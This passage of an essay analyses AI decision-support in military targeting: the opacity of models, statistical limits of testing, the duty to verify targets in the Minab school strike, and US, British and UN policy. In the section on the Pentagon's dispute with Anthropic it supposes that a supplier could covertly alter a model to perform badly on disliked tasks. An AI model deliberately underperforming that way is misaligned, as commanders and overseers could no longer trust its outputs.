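A system can be opaque in practice or in principle. It is opaque in practice if a competent person could follow each part but not the millions of parts together, or if engineers replace it every few weeks, before anyone has finished examining it. It is opaque in principle if no one could understand it even with unlimited time. Large trained models are usually both. A commander who cannot see how such a system works cannot foresee which mistakes it will make, so he cannot limit its use to situations where it works well. If he can foresee that its unpredictability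 is dangerous and uses it anyway, he may be negligent. Investigators may also be unable to reconstruct what went wrong.

This argument is strong in the warehouse case. A commander who knows that the classifier responds to trucks can predict trouble at harvest time, when trucks surround every flour depot in the province. He could not predict it from the classifier's good performance in spring alone, and he is unlikely to discover it by trial and error, because harvest comes once a year and a war may last only weeks.

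But understanding the system would not have told him what was in the building. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could in theory have read the rule that labelled the aircraft a missile, but they would still have had only one minute to decide and no other source of information. Requiring full transparency would also rule out the trained image models that find vehicles people miss. The argument therefore supports restricting where commanders use opaque systems more than banning them.

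### The opacity of human staff

The usual reply is that people are opaque too. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that commanders trust staff officers every day, though nobody can watch a staff officer's judgement form. Experienced people often cannot say how they knew that something was wrong. On this view, trust depends on performance, so a commander has good reason to call an opaque system capable and reliable if engineers have tested it in a great many conditions and it has always worked as they intended.

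Wood uses a more detailed division of trust from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people ask whether someone is reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. It may find and hit enemy vehicles every time but take no account of the civilians beside them. Another system may strike less often because its designers built in restraint. A single trustworthiness score, or a reliability test that counted only hits, would hide these differences.

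Tests are hard to rely on because rare errors take many trials to detect. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, since a system with that rate would pass all n trials about 5 percent of the time. After 300 perfect trials, the error rate could still be 1 percent, or ten wrong targets on a day with 1,000 targets. Ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 perfect trials. The trials must also resemble the war in which the system will be used. Tests run only in spring, for example, do not show how it performs during the harvest.

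Engineers can test an air-defence system many times by flying aircraft past a radar. Nobody can run repeated trials of the opening day of a war against a country whose warehouses they have never inspected. Tested reliability is therefore a good standard for frequent tasks with checkable results, but a weak one for the decisions that worry people most.

Questioning a staff officer also differs from questioning a language model in several ways. A commander can ask the officer what he saw, hear hesitation in his answer and send him back to look again. Research on how people justify their choices suggests that the officer's account of his reasoning may be no more faithful than a language model's, but he can usually separate what he observed from his reasons for a conclusion. If someone had asked the Vincennes's coordinator why he believed the aircraft was descending, he would probably have told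 a confident story, but asking him to read out the altitude would have exposed the mistake.

People also make different mistakes from one another. Twenty analysts looking at twenty flour depots would probably misjudge them in different ways, and some would get them right. One classifier installed at twenty headquarters makes the same mistake about trucks at all of them, so its answers agree even though they are wrong.

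Wood also warns that a system that offers wrong explanations may lose the user's trust altogether, whereas one that offers none at least makes it clear that users must judge for themselves. This loss of trust is possible, but the experiments more often point to the opposite danger, that people believe a bad explanation and keep trusting the system. Wood does not reject explainable AI, but he argues that an explanation helps only someone who already has grounds to trust both the system and its explanations.

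### The operator as a handler

Wood proposes treating opaque systems somewhat like working dogs, with the person in charge as a handler instead of a user. Armies have long relied on animals that nobody fully understands and that sometimes disobey. A handler learns what the dog can do, how its training shaped it and what makes it misbehave, and is responsible for deciding when to let it off the leash. Two Labradors told to fetch may both succeed, but one trained for hunting will crash through obstacles, while one trained as a guide dog will look after its owner first. Similarly, two classifiers with equal scores may behave very differently in a crowded town.

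The proposal improves on a written warning that the system may be wrong, because a handler would know from experience that this classifier overrates trucks and so would look harder at the warehouse. It also makes the handler responsible for the system, as a dog handler is for the dog. Handling would demand more of the person than the twenty-second checks that Israeli officers described, because it requires long experience with a particular system.

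Familiarity does not guarantee accuracy, though. Wood acknowledges that owners do not always predict their pets' behaviour as well as experts do, even if they can sense when something is "off", and says that handlers also need some technical knowledge. Pets also show signs of distress, whereas a classifier shown a flour depot in harvest season still returns its usual 0.82, with no sign that anything is wrong.

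A dog does not change overnight, but Wood and Rebera observe that developers may retrain a model within weeks, and each new version could lose old faults and acquire new ones. A handler's feel for the previous version might then mislead him. A military that relied on such handlers would have to limit updates or retrain the handlers after each one.

Lack of feedback is the largest obstacle. An officer who handles 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, could learn a good deal from those errors. But if he finds out the truth in only one case in twenty, he will on average discover a single error, which is not enough to recognise a pattern. He may grow comfortable with a system whose mistakes he rarely sees. The review of explainable AI similarly reports that relevant explanations become useful only after several interactions with the system.

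Exercises can give officers some of the feedback that war does not. Instructors could give officers hundreds of old cases with known answers, including flour depots, schools beside bases and airliners near a battle, and tell them after each one whether the system was right. According to Hawley, Patriot crews needed similar training. The exercises would also show whether explanations help, because instructors could count how many wrong recommendations officers reject with and without them. But instructors can include only the kinds of error they already know about.

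Wood and Rebera would add judgement and good character, which they consider impossible to write down as rules. In their example, an opaque system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a person watching the video sees that he has no weapon. The example is convincing because of the video, and practical wisdom would have helped an officer much less if he had only the system's score. They also treat judgement as a finite resource that commanders should use carefully, which is hard when mistaken recommendations look exactly like sound ones.

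In the warehouse example, a handler's suspicion of trucks is useful mainly because it gives him a reason to open the dated sources and ask for a photograph of what the trucks unload. If the system doesn't link to its sources and there is no time for another photograph, he can only approve the strike or refuse it on a hunch.

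## Law and policy on machine recommendations

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. This duty still applies to an officer who cannot inspect the sources behind a recommended strike. The main treaties are older than targeting software and do not mention it, so lawyers and defence ministries have had to work out what the duty requires of such an officer.

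### The duty to verify

The duty to take precautions in an attack comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It applies to everyone who plans or decides upon an attack, so it binds both the staff who prepare a strike and the commander who approves it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the US government accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

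"Feasible" means practicable at the time and in the circumstances. Orenstein, a retired US Army lawyer, says in the legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) that what is feasible depends on the surroundings, the time and the resources available, but that target data must at least be reasonably current. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide may have nothing to check, while planners who choose a fixed building weeks ahead can order a new photograph.

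Article 52 of the protocol requires attackers to presume that a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, is civilian if they are in doubt about its use. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its *Law of War Manual* in 2023. Neither text gives a probability at which doubt ends. In the earlier example of a ten-year-old database entry, the chance that the building was still military had fallen to 78 percent. An officer who saw only the label "military" would have no doubt about the building, even though that figure should raise some.

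The law judges both officers on what they could have known, not on how the strike turned out. Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that attackers must gather as much relevant information as they reasonably can beforehand, and that others must then judge them on the information planners had at the time. Both requirements are necessary because, under the second alone, an officer could avoid blame by not seeking information.

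The American manual, as Kumar quotes it, requires people using force to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones in good faith, "based on the information available to them at the time". Several other countries, including Australia, France and the Netherlands, read this duty as requiring accurate intelligence about protected buildings and civilian life before an attack.

### When the basis of a recommendation is hidden

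A commander may rely on intelligence that others have gathered, but must still assess its reliability. In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele extends this duty to software. She argues that if a decision-support system shapes the choice of target, verification must include checks on the system's accuracy. In her view, having a human make the final decision does not satisfy the duty if that person's information came from opaque or poorly tested software.

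This is a sensible demand to make of armed forces, but a single officer would struggle to meet it. Ruling out rare errors takes thousands of trials, and nobody can run those between receiving a recommendation and approving it. Whoever buys the system and puts it into use must therefore be responsible for testing it. The law can accommodate this because what is feasible varies with rank. Commentators quoted by Kumar say that the obligation to obtain information can run up the chain of command "to potentially the highest levels".

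An officer who cannot inspect the software can check the target instead, for example with a recent photograph of a warehouse being unloaded. The recommendation is therefore not unlawful to use just because the software is opaque, but verifying it requires separate evidence.

The law is hardest to apply when an officer has neither a reliable account of the system nor another way to check the target. If the attack can wait, the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target includes waiting. If it cannot, the officer must decide whether a score alone removes the doubt that would require treating a building as civilian. A score from a well-tested system might remove that doubt where real targets are common, but not where they are rare.

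A legal review before a system enters service can also catch problems. Article 36 of the protocol requires one for new weapons and new "means or methods of warfare", but Völkerrechtsblog notes that lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as either. If it doesn't, a state can put a targeting system into service without this review.

### Applying the duty to Minab

The Minab school had been separate from the naval base for about a decade, but the database still listed it as military. Lawyers largely agree that this was a failure of precaution. Orenstein calls it an independent violation of Article 57. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* also concludes that American forces failed to take all feasible precautions. More than 100 US-based international law experts wrote in April that the strike had likely violated humanitarian law.

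The strongest point against the planners is that they had time. Boothby observes that the long military build-up before the war gave them every opportunity to choose targets carefully. Journalists also identified the school from public sources, though their task was somewhat easier because they knew which building to look up, while the planners had more than 1,000 targets. But a hundred analysts could probably have checked all the targets within a day, so the organisation could have verified them, even if not every officer in it could.

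American procedure also includes a military lawyer in the targeting process at each level of command. Orenstein points out that a lawyer who relied on the same outdated label would not have found the mistake. Legal approval in such a case is not an independent check on the original judgement.

He also asks whether anyone looked at the effects of the first missile before the next ones arrived, because the duty of care continues throughout an attack. The second missile reportedly hit the school within a minute, so there was probably no time to look. To allow time for that check, the planners would have had to build in a pause beforehand.

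Iran also had a duty to protect its own civilians, and Boothby thinks it clearly breached that duty by having a school so close to a military compound. The criticism is fair, but a defender's breach does not release an attacker from the duty to verify its targets.

Whether the strike was a crime is far more disputed. AsiaOne reports that the UN fact-finding mission found recklessness. The table lists this finding alongside the other views.

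| Question | Test | Views on Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attack unlawfully hit a civilian building? | Whether the target was in fact military; the United States also accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith | Orenstein: a violation on its face |
| Did the attackers verify the target adequately? | Everything practicable at the time | Orenstein, Amnesty International and the UN mission: no |
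| Was it a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court? | Intent and knowledge | Orenstein: unlikely on the known facts |
| Was it a war crime if recklessness is enough? | Taking a known and unjustified risk | UN mission: yes; Kumar: possibly |
| Was it dereliction under US military law? | A known duty, neglected on purpose or through negligence | Orenstein: the most realistic charge, if someone can trace the failure to a person |

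The disagreement is over whether recklessness counts as wilfulness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The US military generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. Kumar cites the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as an example. The military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but said that the label "war crimes" typically applies only to intentional acts.

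The UN mission wrote that the United States had fired "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It is unclear who was aware. One analyst reportedly knew that the building was a school, but the finding never reached the people who developed the target. An investigator can combine what everyone in a government knew and conclude that the state was reckless, but a court needs to know what a person had in mind to convict them. This may be partly why Rona judged that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

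In a close precedent, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor reviewed the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The committee stressed that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, but it advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. Officers at Central Command could likewise argue that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given them the wrong label.

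A charge of dereliction of duty does not require proof of intent, but it applies only to military personnel. Prosecutors could not bring it against a civilian analyst who failed to update a database or an engineer at Palantir who designed a screen without dates.

JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* relays the argument that the military blindly followed an AI recommendation. No public evidence establishes this, but whether it happened could affect who was at fault. If the officers saw a ten-year-old date and ignored it, they were at least careless. If the platform did not show the date, their belief was more reasonable, and whoever approved the display bears more of the blame. Orenstein suggests that software may have "laundered" the old label by making it falsely appear to be the result of analysis.

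In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined whether the available evidence showed a violation in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, then turned to accountability in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law cannot give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. The standard of reasonably available information explains much of the difficulty, since outsiders can count the dead within weeks but cannot see what the planners had on their screens until somebody publishes it. Boothby therefore wants the inquiry to establish which sources nobody consulted and whether any doubts reached the decision-makers. He says its findings and evidence should be public, except where national security prevents it.

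### American policy and its gap

The Pentagon's best-known rules on machines and force are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With some exceptions, senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before use. Engineers must test it under realistic conditions, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

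The directive treats software that finds, cues and ranks targets as a feature of semi-autonomous weapons, which it exempts from the senior review as long as an operator selects the targets. Maven is not a weapon, so it falls largely outside these rules. If engineers installed the same classifier in a drone that fires by itself and in a platform where an officer approves each strike, only the drone would need the review. The platform would be exempt even if the officer had the 72 seconds per decision that the Army's goals imply and accepted nearly every recommendation.

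There is reason to treat the two differently. A person who can refuse is a safeguard that the drone lacks, and requiring senior review of every program that informs a decision would cover weather forecasts and spreadsheets. But the exemption assumes that the person checks the recommendation independently. That depends on the time and evidence he has, and the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes neither.

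One of the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for all its AI in 2020 partly fills this gap. Under it, systems should be "traceable", meaning that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. Applied strictly, the principle would have required a record of when somebody last checked the school's entry. However, an officer may not be able to see a data source before a strike even if an auditor can trace it a month later, and the principle does not require anyone to stop a strike when the source cannot be traced.

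The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 put much more weight on speed. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and build an "AI-first" force, as quoted in Völkerrechtsblog. The strategy also required officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts so that suppliers could not add restrictions. In March, during the Minab inquiry, a memo made Maven a program of record, with long-term funding and a wider role. Permanent status could bring more oversight, since Congress can attach conditions to a regular budget line.

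Congress has started to consider rules for machine recommendations. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson's July commentary, describes a defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee that would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that helps or significantly shapes planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. This would cover Maven, and the committee would probably not have needed to propose the change if existing policy already covered it.

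Hudson goes further and proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically trigger the system's suspension in comparable missions, an independent review, and a public explanation of the system's part. He borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features once failures pass an agreed limit.

His rule has the advantage that nobody would first have to prove that AI caused the deaths, which outsiders have been unable to do for Minab. But Maven now holds the maps, sensor feeds and damage assessments as well as the recommendations, so suspending all of it would send staff back to printouts and separate databases, where an old entry might be even harder to spot. Suspending only the target recommendations and leaving the images available would be easier to defend.

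### Britain's broader rule

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive covers AI across defence, not only weapons, so it would apply to a British equivalent of Maven. Teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers are answerable for responsible use in their parts of the organisation.

One British principle, "understanding", requires that the people concerned appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. It is closer than the American principle to what the officer at the warehouse needs, because it covers the output in front of him as well as the methods behind it.

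The word "appropriately" leaves British officials as much room for interpretation as "appropriate" leaves American ones. JSP 936 is also an internal instruction, which a minister can change and which gives the victims of a strike no right to sue. Its wider scope is a better design on paper, but Britain has not tested it in a campaign of 1,000 targets a day, so nobody knows yet whether it leads to better checks.

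### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers may try to restrict how a system is used when the government does not. Anthropic, whose Claude model ran inside Maven during the Iran war, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that might compromise military systems. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

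The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk, and the majority agreed. The military's concern is understandable, because a commander cannot read the numbers inside a trained model and could not readily tell if a supplier had changed it to perform badly at tasks the supplier disliked. The supplier's influence also raises a democratic objection, since voters can remove the officials who set the rules for war but not the managers of a software company.

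Anthropic's side also has a good case. A company that openly states its limits on use before a sale gives the buyer a chance to choose another supplier, and developers may know better than their customers where a model is unreliable. Every supplier can also alter its model, including those that accept all lawful uses, although a supplier that has objected to some uses gives the military more reason to worry.

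In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That designation was made under a different law, so the company can win one case and lose the other. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

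Neither of the limits Anthropic sought would obviously have covered recommending a target that a person then approved. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both, Claude could still have helped rank the targets in Iran. The dispute also matters to commanders because officers who had learned where one model went wrong would have to start again with its replacement. Hudson cites a Reuters report that Palantir would have to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven.

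### The Geneva talks and the Red Cross

International talks have also focused on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for these weapons. Experts have two years to write the text. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that the conference did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

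Software that only recommends targets appears to fall outside the negotiations on autonomous weapons. The experts' earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages a target without human intervention in those tasks, which excludes a platform where an officer approves each strike. Unless the negotiators widen that definition, even a binding treaty would not cover Lavender and Maven, which would remain subject to the general duty to verify targets. The treaty might also encourage states to add a quick human approval to systems it would otherwise cover.

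The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, would go further on both kinds of system. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Hudson's commentary reports that, for military AI in general, the committee recommends reviews after operations and retesting or suspending any system that raises concerns about reliability, safety or the law. These recommendations would apply to decision support, but no state has to follow them.

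Governments that resist stricter rules reply that delay also kills people, especially those under attack. A Patriot crew had roughly 90 seconds to act against one type of Iraqi missile, and a requirement to inspect the source of every track could have left a city undefended. The argument also applies to some strikes on ground targets. In the example Cebrowski showed Congress in 1999, a weapon fired at a moving target was nearly useless after 13 minutes. A mandatory ten-minute review would have used up most of that time, and an enemy that ignored such a rule would have avoided the delay.

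This objection is strong against a single fixed procedure for every recommendation, but much weaker against requirements that adjust to the time available, as requirements to do what is "feasible" already do. A rule against striking a fixed building without a recent image and a dated source would not have slowed a Patriot crew, and would have delayed the attack on the Minab base by about the time needed to look at a photograph. The difficult cases fall between these two. For example, a mobile launcher may have stopped beside an apartment block and be ready to fire within minutes. The commander may then have to act on a recommendation he cannot check, and stricter rules would save some of the people in the building but risk the deaths of others where the missile lands.
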